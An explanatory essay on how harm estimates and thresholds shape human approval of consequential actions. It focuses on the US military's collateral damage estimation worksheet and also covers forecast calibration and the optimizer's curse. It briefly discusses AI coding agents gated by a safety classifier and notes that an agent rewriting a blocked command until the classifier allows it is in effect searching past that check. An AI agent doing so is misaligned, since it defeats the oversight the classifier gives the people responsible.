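# How numerical harm estimates shape human approval of consequential AI actions

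## What a harm estimate is and where it enters an approval

A harm estimate is a number, or a label derived from one, that forecasts how much harm an action will do or how likely the harm is. Armed forces, courts and public agencies use such estimates before making decisions that are hard to undo. A person, called the approver, then consents to the action or refuses it, and usually has the estimate when deciding. The longest record comes from military strikes, for which analysts estimate civilian casualties in advance. Some judges see scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and some child-welfare offices score calls that report abuse or neglect. Software companies now score the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by doing things such as running commands or sending files.

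### One strike from proposal to signature

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is the US military's procedure for forecasting harm to civilians from a planned strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that a later edition has replaced, reduces the procedure to five questions. Is this the right target? Are civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon, or another use of the same one, spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties will the attack cause? Is that harm excessive for what the attack gains, and does the decision have to go to a higher level of command?

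In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a planner proposes to bomb a warehouse where an armed group stores rockets. Analysts confirm the building's identity and use. The blast would reach an apartment block, even with a smaller bomb or a different aimpoint. So an analyst estimates casualties using a formula that combines floor area, typical occupancy and the weapon's effects. The estimate is 6 casualties by day, when most residents are out, and 14 by night.

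The analyst then compares both figures with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval. Suppose the NCV is 10. The day figure is below it, so the strike is labelled "5 Low" (5 is the fifth and last level of analysis) with the restriction "Day attack only", and a commander in the theatre can approve it. If both figures had exceeded 10, the strike would have been labelled "5 High" and needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the authority. The commander reads the file, decides whether the harm is excessive, and signs or refuses.

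### Estimate, uncertainty, threshold and label

That file contains four things which people often run together.

The harm estimate is the 6, which is a forecast of how large the harm would be. A judge's risk score is a forecast of how likely harm is, and some scales combine size and likelihood, so two harm estimates with the same value may measure different things.

The uncertainty is how far the true number could be from 6. The military worksheet produces one figure for each time of day, without a margin of error, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders not to treat such values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They also require analysts to tell the commander, on the graphic or aloud, how good the sources are and what assumptions and errors come with the techniques they used to reduce the harm. The method does not count passers-by whose presence nobody could predict,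 weapons that malfunction, or secondary explosions. The last omission matters a good deal for a warehouse full of rockets. The figure also doesn't account for the possibility that the warehouse is the wrong building, and a footnote in the instruction attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets.

The threshold, here 10, is the value above which an action is refused or goes to a higher authority. The President and the Secretary of Defense set it as policy for a given operation, regardless of anything about the apartment block, and if they set none, the regional commander may. A medical example shows more clearly what such a choice involves. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often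 use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. When researchers consulted clinicians in several countries, they found that defensible thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A woman with an estimated risk of 20% would get the advanced operation under a 5% threshold and the conservative one under a 40% threshold.

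Besides sorting cases, a threshold can prompt people to discuss how much harm is acceptable. The Pentagon took the NCV out of its doctrine in 2018. Defense Daily quoted Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying that without an NCV "you don't have the forcing mechanism" for a conversation about which civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous.

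The label, or verdict, is "5 Low", which means only that the estimate did not exceed the threshold. If the NCV were lowered to 5, the same strike, with six expected casualties, would become "5 High". A strike with no expected casualties can carry the same "5 Low" as the warehouse. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts write the casualty figure next to the label so the commander can see both. An approver who receives only the label cannot tell how close the estimate was to the threshold, or whether the threshold was cautious or lax.

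### Calibration and discrimination

How much an approver should rely on an estimate depends partly on its calibration, the agreement between forecasts and outcomes. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event. For a forecast of size, such as a casualty count, the simplest equivalent is that the estimates for many strikes add up to about the number of people hurt. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well the estimates rank harmful actions above harmless ones.

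Suppose an AI agent proposes ten actions, two of which would do harm. A tool estimates a 0.8% chance of harm for each of those two and 0.1% for each of the other eight. Its discrimination is perfect, because it ranks both harmful actions above every harmless one. But its calibration is poor, because its estimates imply about one harmful action in forty such batches, and this batch alone contains two. An approver who refuses only actions rated above 1% would approve all ten, including the two harmful ones.

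A second tool gives each of the ten actions a 20% chance of harm. Two of the ten do harm, so the tool is calibrated on this batch. But it doesn't help in choosing between the actions, because a 10% threshold stops all ten and a 30% threshold stops none.

Real tools fail in less extreme ways, but the effect on decisions can still be large. The 2019 paper describes two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a random patient who has the event scores higher than a random patient who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. NICE Framingham did slightly better on this measure, at 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, so a choice based on discrimination alone would have favored it. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With the traditional threshold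 of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2-2011, which was well calibrated.

Checking calibration takes many cases. The same paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. For actions that seldom go badly wrong, collecting that many cases may take years.

### The legal rule contains no number

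The commander's last question is whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated, and even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 6 casualties would not settle it. This test is the rule of proportionality in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Harm covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects taken together, so a casualty count covers only part of it. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) reports general agreement that the rule is part of customary law.

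The rule does not fix how many civilian deaths are too many. Military manuals give easy cases at the extremes. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city is excessive, but striking an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field is not. For cases between these extremes, the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) allows commanders "a fairly broad margin of judgment", provided they gather the information they can and weigh it reasonably and in good faith.

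Two of Gillard's examples, both from 2010 and concerning the war in Afghanistan, show how broad the margin is. The NATO-led force there ordered commanders to determine that no civilians were present before approving an air strike. A German federal prosecutor, reviewing a strike on two stolen fuel tankers with a Taliban regional commander nearby, concluded that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate. The order was policy, which may be stricter than the law the prosecutor was applying.

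An NCV is also policy, and it can be looser or stricter than the law. Six casualties may be excessive if the warehouse holds only a few rusted rockets, even though the label is "5 Low", and fourteen may be lawful if the group is about to fire the rockets at a city. Gillard accepts that estimation methods help commanders to put a value on the expected harm, but she writes that the judgement of whether that harm is excessive "cannot result from the application of a mechanical formula".

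The word "expected" makes legality depend on what a reasonable commander could have foreseen with the information available at the time, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a violation. The estimate on file is therefore also evidence of what the approver foresaw. This is a reason to calculate carefully, but it also gives approvers a reason to want a low number on file.

### Errors of judgment, and who answers for the decision

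Anchoring is the tendency for a later judgment to stay close to a number seen first. A commander who reads "6" before studying the imagery may settle on something near 6, even if the imagery suggests that more people are in the building. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts alert the commander when they cannot work from imagery less than 90 days old. A commander who accepts "5 Low" from the software and disregards that warning shows automation bias. The two often occur together, but a colleague's guess can also cause anchoring, and automation bias can occur when a machine shows only a green light and no number.

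Responsibility laundering means using a number to make an approval look as if nobody chose it, or as if the tool did. It concerns who answers for the decision, so it can happen even when the estimate is accurate and the judgment sound. A commander may study everything, decide well, and still answer an inquiry by pointing to the strike's "low" rating. Anchoring and automation bias are errors of judgment, which better information or more careful checking might reduce. They can occur without laundering, as when a badly anchored commander accepts all of the blame.

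*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), a legal article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that over-reliance on computational models may both displace the judgment that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. This is an argument about risk, and measuring the size of the effect on approvers requires experiments and field data.

### Strikes, courts and agents

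Most of that evidence comes from outside the military, so its value depends on how similar those settings are to military ones. In all of them, somebody forecasts harm, the organisation may set a cut-off, and a person has the authority to depart from the forecast. The tools are also becoming more alike. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes collateral damage tools that use machine learning to combine data on urban density and the location of critical infrastructure. This makes them more like a court's risk score than the 2015 worksheet was.

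The estimate enters at different points in different settings. In a strike, it helps determine who the approver is and then informs that person. A judge has the case regardless of the score, which is one more item in the file. With AI agents, the estimate increasingly determines whether any person sees the action at all. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally showed its user an approval prompt before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a model called a classifier allows or blocks each action. Approval prompts return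 when the agent cannot make progress, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The stakes and pace of approvals differ greatly. A strike can kill people within minutes of being approved. A judge's error can jail someone needlessly or release someone who goes on to hurt others, and a child-welfare screener's error can leave a child in danger or send investigators to a blameless family. The typical harm from a coding agent is deleted data or leaked code, which may be serious for a company and is sometimes reversible. Certified analysts normally prepare a strike estimate in an operations centre, but for fleeting targets the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow aircrew or forward observers to give a spoken estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a "degraded mode". Anthropic reports that users of coding agents faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and approved 97% of the prompts.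 Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness, but this kind of approval has little in common with a commander's approval of a strike.

The settings also differ in what anyone learns afterwards. Courts keep records of missed hearings and new arrests. A child-welfare office that screens out a call may hear of later abuse only if somebody calls again. After a military strike, the attacker often cannot visit the site where people died. Software keeps logs, and Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged on a scale from 0, for overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Those grades measure harm after the event, but a company could check its forecasts against records of this kind.

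In every setting, outcomes are known only for approved actions, because refused ones never happen. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. Nobody finds out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have reoffended if released, or whether a strike that a commander turned down would have hurt the estimated 30 people or none.

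## How the US military calculates expected civilian casualties

A trained analyst can calculate the expected civilian casualties of a strike with a worksheet and a calculator. The worksheet is part of CJCSI 3160.01B, an instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in December 2015. Analysts use it only at the last of five levels of analysis, so a strike that passes at an earlier level gets a label but no casualty figure.

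### Which edition is public

The Joint Chiefs restricted the 2015 instruction to government networks, but the Defense Department later released it. It appears to be the newest edition available to the public. Defense Daily describes a later edition, version C, as classified, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites version E, dated 31 July 2024.

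Version C also reflects the removal of the NCV. Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that the military had not found NCVs "either effective or useful".

Much of the rest of the method seems to have survived. The Joint Targeting School, which trains the analysts, still teaches five levels and gives students a casualty worksheet. Its longest lesson, on level 5, lasts three hours. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same course material, as does a NATO centre in Britain. But the syllabus does not mention the NCV, and public documents do not make clear what now separates "low" from "high" at level 5.

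The rules on who may approve a strike have probably changed as well. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who say that the Trump administration lowered the authorization level for lethal force. The procedure below comes from the 2015 edition, which still includes the NCV.

### Five levels of analysis

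At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, or around the point the weapon should hit, and looks for civilians and civilian property inside it. If the area is clear, the result is "low" and the analysis normally stops. If it isn't, the result is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level. A "high" therefore means only that more analysis is needed, except at level 5, where it can be the final result.

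| Level | What the analyst considers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% chance of serious wounds to one exposed person |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons as a class | The same |
| 3 | A particular weapon | The same |
| 4 | A particular weapon under tighter restrictions, and the construction of nearby buildings | Under 1% structural damage from blast |
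| 5 | How many people are in the hazard area from level 3 or 4 | The NCV |

The size of the hazard area comes from tables of distances, which a joint group of weapons specialists compiles from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. Each distance accounts for how far the weapon's effects reach and how far from the intended point the weapon may land. The allowance for a miss combines two errors, one in locating the target and one in delivering the weapon. Each error is expressed as a radius that should contain 90% of cases, and the specialists combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, hypothetical errors of 6 and 8 metres give an allowance of √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. The specialists round the published distances up.

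Each level adds restrictions on the attack to shrink the hazard area until it contains no civilians or civilian objects. A "1 Low" carries no tactical restrictions, while a "4 Low" requires the commander to use a particular weapon in a particular way. The label therefore depends on the plan of attack as well as the place, so a house that is "high" at levels 1, 2 and 3 may end up as "4 Low" even if no one nearby has moved. Tighter restrictions can also raise the risk to the attacking forces and the chance that the mission fails. The Joint Chiefs of Staff present the method as a way to balance those risks against the risk to civilians.

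The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex step. Besides drawing a circle around the target, the analyst confirms that somebody has positively identified it and that the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may attack, permit a strike on it. The analyst also checks whether civilians use the target, whether the enemy is holding human shields there, and whether a hit could release toxic chemicals or cause a flood. Much of this work depends on imagery. The 2009 edition told commands to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested the area had changed. The 2015 edition allows older images as long as the commander is warned.

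Some targets go to level 5 regardless of intermediate results. A "dual-use" target, such as a factory that supplies both an army and civilians, always requires a casualty estimate. So does a target with human shields who are there unwillingly or unknowingly, or whose willingness is unknown. A target also receives a final label of level 5 if an open-air civilian site, such as a park, lies inside the level 3 area. A target that needed level 5 analysis keeps that classification even if the casualty estimate is zero.

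### What the 10% limit means

At levels 1 to 3, the hazard area ends where a single person's probability of a serious wound falls below 10%. This applies to someone standing unprotected in a summer-weight uniform on open rolling terrain. A wound is serious if it incapacitates the person and needs treatment at a medical facility.

The 10% limit does not account for how many people are nearby, so it is not the chance that the strike hurts anybody. Suppose 20 people are standing just beyond the edge of the hazard area, and each independently has a 9% chance of serious wounds. The expected number of seriously wounded people is 20 × 0.09, or 1.8. The chance that at least one of them is seriously wounded is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. If the same field is empty, the chance is zero. Both strikes can be rated "low", and neither produces a casualty figure, because analysts count only people inside the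 hazard area.

The example shows that a limit on each person's risk puts no fixed limit on the risk from the whole strike. For the same reason, the 10% is not a forecast that one in ten such strikes will cause injuries. The example is deliberately unfavourable. Crowds seldom gather exactly at the edge of a hazard area, the risk falls with distance, and the published distances include some padding, so the arithmetic does not show that strikes labelled "low" usually hurt people.

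Level 4 replaces this limit with one for buildings. Analysts assume that civilians are indoors, where walls give some protection from fragments, and estimate how much the blast would damage the structures. The instruction defines this limit inconsistently. In the overview, it is less than 1% fractional structural damage, which is an amount of damage. In the detailed appendix, it is a probability of less than 1% that such damage occurs. The two limits are not equivalent, because a building might have a very small chance of severe damage.

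The method uses damage to buildings as a proxy for injury to people because it assumes that people indoors are mostly hurt by collapsing structures and flying debris. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the effects of debris thrown by the blast "have not been characterized", although forces have seen in operations that this debris is a significant hazard. A "4 Low" result can therefore omit a known danger to people indoors.

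### The casualty formula

At level 5 the analyst lists every civilian building or outdoor site that the hazard area touches, leaving out any that something else shields from the weapon's effects. For each one, the analyst calculates:

**Casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor**

The glossary defines a casualty using a general military term for personnel losses, which covers both the injured and the dead. An estimate of 6 therefore means that six people are expected to be killed or injured. The formula does not estimate deaths and injuries separately.

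To find the affected area, the analyst multiplies a building's length by its width and number of floors, then by the share of the building inside the hazard area. The analyst estimates that share to the nearest 5%.

Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a table for the country or region, with a row for each kind of building and columns for day, night and "episodic" events such as religious holidays. Housing, for example, has separate rows for upper- and middle-class homes in towns, for slums, and for poor villages. The released instruction contains only a blank version of the table, without the actual densities.

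The military's regional commands are responsible for these tables and set priorities for them with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The densities are supposed to be standard maximums for each activity, which should push estimates up. But their accuracy depends on the underlying data. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures, and that this old data gave the models a built-in bias.

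Analysts may replace the table's density with better information about a particular place, such as surveillance showing when residents come and go. The refined estimate is valid only while that surveillance stays current. A Pentagon strategy launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. According to Allam, the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025.

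The casualty factor is the fraction of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. People at outdoor sites get 1.0. People in a neighbouring building get 0.25 if the building touches only the outer part of the hazard area, and 1.0 if any portion of it reaches the inner part. A small correction to a building's measured distance can therefore quadruple its casualty estimate, although the danger to the people inside presumably changes much more gradually.

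For a dual-use target, analysts instead count everyone in the affected part as a civilian casualty, a factor of 1.0, unless intelligence shows more specifically who is there.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, errors in them multiply too. If the density in the table is half the true figure, and the analyst uses a factor of 0.25 for a building that should get 1.0, the estimate will be one eighth of what it should be. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the inputs may be wrong even when the total looks plausible.

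The analyst adds up the results for all the sites, separately for day, night and any special event. The analyst then adds to these sums any human shields, except voluntary ones, and any casualties that specialist agencies expect from chemical releases or floods. The analyst rounds up to the next whole number only after these additions. For example, two buildings with estimates of 1.2 each add up to 2.4, which rounds up to 3, whereas rounding each building separately would give 4.

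### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an apartment building stands next to a target. It is 100 feet long, 50 feet wide and three floors high, so it has 15,000 square feet of floor space. A quarter of that lies in the hazard area, which makes the affected area 3,750 square feet. The example uses invented population densities of 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 6 by night, and an invented NCV of 5. Nobody else is at risk.

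If the building touches only the outer part of the hazard area, the casualty factor is 0.25. The day estimate is 3.75 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.875, which rounds up to 2. The night estimate is 3.75 × 6 × 0.25 = 5.625, which rounds up to 6. If part of the building reaches the inner part of the area, the factor is 1.0 and the unrounded figures are four times as large.

| Casualty factor | Day estimate | Night estimate | Label with an NCV of 5 |
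|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.875, rounded up to 2 | 5.625, rounded up to 6 | 5 Low, day attack only |
| 1.0 | 7.5, rounded up to 8 | 22.5, rounded up to 23 | 5 High |

Both rows of the table have the same building, residents and NCV. A commander in the theatre can approve a daytime strike with the lower factor, but the higher factor puts both figures above 5, and the decision then normally goes to Washington.

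As with the warehouse, "low" means only "at or under the limit". The glossary defines it as below a set level, but under the rule for level 5, an estimate equal to the NCV also counts as low. With the factor of 0.25 and an NCV of 2, the daytime strike would still be "5 Low".

A strike can get the label if its estimate is acceptable in just one period. If the estimate for the building were 5 by day and 200 by night, the strike would still be labeled "5 Low", with the restriction that it take place by day. The restriction therefore matters as much as the label, and a delay of a few hours can invalidate both.

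Limits have also varied by target. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the NCV for Osama bin Laden would be 30, while for a low-level commander it was typically zero. Under an NCV of 30, a strike that analysts expected to kill or injure 30 civilians would be rated "5 Low". Because estimates are rounded up, under an NCV of zero a strike with 0.1 expected casualties gets the same "5 High" rating as one with 40.

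An attack's approval does not depend only on whether the estimate is "high" or "low". Every "5 High" target counts as "sensitive" and goes through a special review, unless commanders have received delegated authority. A target with a "low" estimate can also be sensitive, for example if an attack might have serious political consequences or release a toxic cloud. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the method should not be the sole justification for delaying an attack on a lawful military target. Military objectives, risk to friendly forces and other considerations may outweigh the estimate, although the law of war still applies.

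### What the estimate leaves out

Every figure on the worksheet is based on the assumption that the military has identified the target correctly. The analyst checks that someone has identified the target but does not have to make the identification. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's opening question to reflect that identification is not primarily the analyst's responsibility.

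Suppose that the target in the worked example is a home with 12 civilians in it, but intelligence officers have mistaken it for a purely military headquarters. The worksheet has lines for nearby civilian sites and for dual-use targets, but nobody enters the occupants of a building they believe to be wholly military, so the day estimate remains 2. No change to the population table would correct this error. According to the footnote, misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents, which makes the omission a particular problem for anyone who relies on the estimate.

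Even when the target is correctly identified, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's method excludes malfunctions, unpredictable passers-by, secondary explosions, unknown delivery errors and changes that an operator makes to the planned delivery. Its tables generally assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the hazard can extend significantly further on flat, open ground. Analysts are supposed to account for predictable crowds, such as a parade or the traffic around a football match.

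Secondary explosions alone can make an estimate irrelevant. In March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers in a Mosul building set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died, according to Defense Department findings reported by Defense Daily.

The instruction requires no estimate for some attacks, including direct fire from tanks, machine guns, and many of the guns and rockets on aircraft. The stated reason is that the danger to bystanders comes from where the rounds land, while the method deals with the explosive effects of a warhead. Commanders must still apply the law of war to these attacks.

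A casualty count is also a poor measure of damage to property and services. If planners cannot keep a weapon's effects away from a major civilian power line, and nothing else civilian is at risk, the label is "5 Low". The expected casualties may be zero even though a town could lose its electricity.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the resulting estimate a "conservative characterization" of the risk. Several choices in the method are conservative, including the use of maximum densities and rounding up. But most of the factors it omits, such as malfunctions, passers-by and secondary explosions, usually add casualties. Finding out whether the cautious choices make up for the omissions requires comparing estimates with the casualties that followed.

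### Estimates under time pressure

Analysts who make formal estimates take a five-day training course at the Joint Targeting School. To qualify, they must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails has to repeat the whole course before trying again. Students learn to do the analysis by hand and are introduced to the automated software after the exams.

The spoken field estimates for fleeting targets can come from aircrew, forward observers, or a controller who directs air attacks from the ground. Someone should document each estimate for later review. Commanders who authorise field estimates are supposed to ensure that the people making them use the standard concepts and tables, and that the approval chain includes a certified analyst, who need not be the person making the estimate.

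Level 4 typically cannot be used in the field. It requires knowing how nearby buildings are constructed, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff say is time-consuming and depends on a lot of intelligence.

Moving targets add a further difficulty to both formal and informal estimates. Whoever approves the strike must rely on a prediction of how far the vehicle will be from the nearest civilians when the weapon detonates, and the vehicle may turn or speed up while the weapon is in the air. Analysts can prepare by drawing hazard areas around the buildings along a likely route to show where a strike would be rated "high". They still have to judge, with reasonable confidence, that the vehicle will be outside those areas when the weapon detonates.

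Even a formal estimate goes out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates "perishable" because a street that was empty when the analyst studied it may be full by the time the commander approves the strike.

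## What the mathematics says about approving by a threshold

An approver who wants to do more good than harm can approve an action if the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm is less than the benefit. Suppose an AI agent proposes a server clean-up that would save a company $50 but might destroy data worth $10,000. Dividing the benefit by the harm shows that the clean-up is worth approving only if the probability of destroying the data is below 0.5%. If the data were worth $1 million, the limit would be 0.005%.

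The rule therefore produces a different threshold for each action. An organisation that applies one threshold to every action assumes that the ratio of benefit to harm never changes. Peter Gersten described NCVs that were higher for more important targets, which roughly allows for differences in benefit.

The rule also assumes that harm and benefit can be measured in the same unit, which is hard to accept when the harm is deaths. It treats a 1% chance of killing 100 people as exactly as bad as killing one person for certain, though many people would think the gamble worse. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, whether or not one gives catastrophes extra weight. The rule is therefore a minimum standard of caution.

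### Testing the forecasts

Nobody knows the true probability of harm, so the approver uses a forecast. This works if the forecast is calibrated, meaning that P(harm | forecast = q) = q for every value q the tool gives. An approver who sees a forecast of 2% and approves only if the benefit exceeds 2% of the harm then gains on average. Calibration matters most near the threshold. A tool can be right on average across all actions and still give 1% to a group of actions whose real risk is 5%.

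*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the usual score for probability forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible score. Brier's own version counted rain and no rain separately, which doubles every figure. In a set of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

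Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. If someone scores the estimates, an analyst who understates the chance of harm to help get a plan approved will therefore get a worse score on average.

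The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so the less useful tool can get the better score. In the earlier example of ten agent actions, the tool with perfect discrimination scores about 0.197, which is worse than the 0.16 for the tool that gave every action 20%. The score also barely distinguishes between tools when harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 does harm, a tool that always forecasts zero scores 0.001, and a calibrated tool that always forecasts 0.1% scores 0.000999. Comparing forecasts with outcomes band by band is therefore also useful. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained half the time when the forecast was 80% or more.

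### Forecasts that assume the target is right

Suppose an analyst forecasts a 1% chance that a strike will harm civilians, assuming that the target is what the intelligence officers think it is. But 5% of targets are wrong, and strikes on wrong targets harm civilians 60% of the time. The true risk is

**0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%**

or about 4%. With a threshold of 2%, the commander approves the strike in good faith, and the real risk is twice what the policy allows.

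About three quarters of that risk comes from wrong targets. If better analysis of the weapon cut the 1% to 0.1%, the total would fall only to 3.1%, and no improvement to the weapon could bring it below 3%. Halving the share of wrong targets would cut the total to about 2.5%. The military's casualty method assumes the target has been identified correctly, so its estimates are conditional forecasts of this kind.

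Ord and colleagues apply the same formula to any argument that a risk is small. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall probability is about one in a million. The report's own figure barely affects the result.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider in New York would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, far more than the risk being estimated. The collider had run for five years before two researchers found a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected version gave an even lower risk,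 so the gap turned out to be harmless, but nobody had known that in advance. An omission did matter in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction.

Ord and colleagues accept that a hidden flaw in an ordinary estimate could just as well mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate close to zero can't fall much, so allowing for error nearly always raises it.

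It is hard to find the two extra numbers, how often the assumption fails and how much harm follows when it does. For strikes, investigations of past incidents could supply rough values, which would be better than leaving the terms out. The other remedy is an independent check. If a second team caught four in five of the wrong targets, the risk of the remaining strikes would be about 1.6%, but it would stay near 4% if both teams relied on the same mistaken informant. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red" team to argue that the danger is real.

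### Searching for a plan that passes

Suppose planners draw up five plans for the same operation, each of which would hurt 10 people. The analysts' estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. If the planners put forward the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 6.5, which is about 3.5 too low.

Even if nobody manipulates the estimates and each is as likely to be too high as too low, the lowest of five is usually too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. They described decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. Similarly, when people choose the option with the lowest estimated harm, the actual harm tends to be greater than estimated. For equally good options, the average error is 0.56 standard deviations with two options,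 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options that differ. Adapted to harm, it compares the chosen plan with the plan that is truly safest. The chosen plan's estimated harm is no higher than the safest plan's, or the planners would have picked the safest plan, and its true harm is no lower. So the chosen plan's true harm exceeds its estimate by at least as much as the safest plan's does. For the safest plan that excess averages zero, so on average the chosen plan's true harm is at least as high as its estimate.

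A threshold gives people a reason to search. The table continues the example with a threshold of 6, which none of the plans should pass.

| Plans examined | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate is under 6 | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9% | 10 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 17% | 10 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 38% | 10 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 62% | 10 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 94% | 10 |

Each new plan is another chance to underestimate the harm. Planners who stop at the first plan that passes will need 11 attempts on average, and that plan's estimate will average about 4.6. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this problem for cases where someone accepts an option because its estimate meets a threshold. An AI agent that rewrites a blocked command until a classifier allows it is running the same search, even if nobody meant it to evade anything.

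Planners still have reason to look for safer plans, because a smaller bomb or a different hour may really spare people, and the curse affects only the part of the apparent improvement that is due to error. The curse is worst when the options' true values are equal. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their own simulation, the average error is 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart (the original paper had 0.22), and 0.85 for three equal options. Choosing by estimate still picks the best of the three unequal options 73% of the time. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all five estimates use the same wrong population figure, choosing among them doesn't make that error worse.

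Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by moving it towards the value one would have expected beforehand. If errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the true harm of such plans varies around its average with a standard deviation of τ, the estimate should keep a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of its distance from the average. Suppose such plans hurt 10 people on average and σ and τ are both 3. The share is then one half, and an estimate of 6.5 becomes 8.25. If all the plans would do the same harm, τ is zero and the corrected estimate is 10. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to know these distributions, and a new kind of operation has no history from which to learn them.

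An easier remedy is to have different analysts make a fresh estimate of the chosen plan. In the example, the fresh estimate would average 10, because its errors did not affect which plan was chosen. This stops working if the planners respond to an unfavorable estimate by discarding it and searching for another plan, so the approver also needs to know how many plans they tried before this one.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

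All of these corrections need a record of forecasts and outcomes, and the threshold determines which outcomes the record includes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this problem in bail decisions.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. A tool rates 900 of them below the threshold, and the approver allows those and refuses the other 100. Of the 900 allowed actions, 9 do harm. The harm rate for all 1,000 would be 0.9% if none of the refused actions would have done harm, and 10.9% if all of them would have. The approver can't tell from the record where in that range the rate falls.

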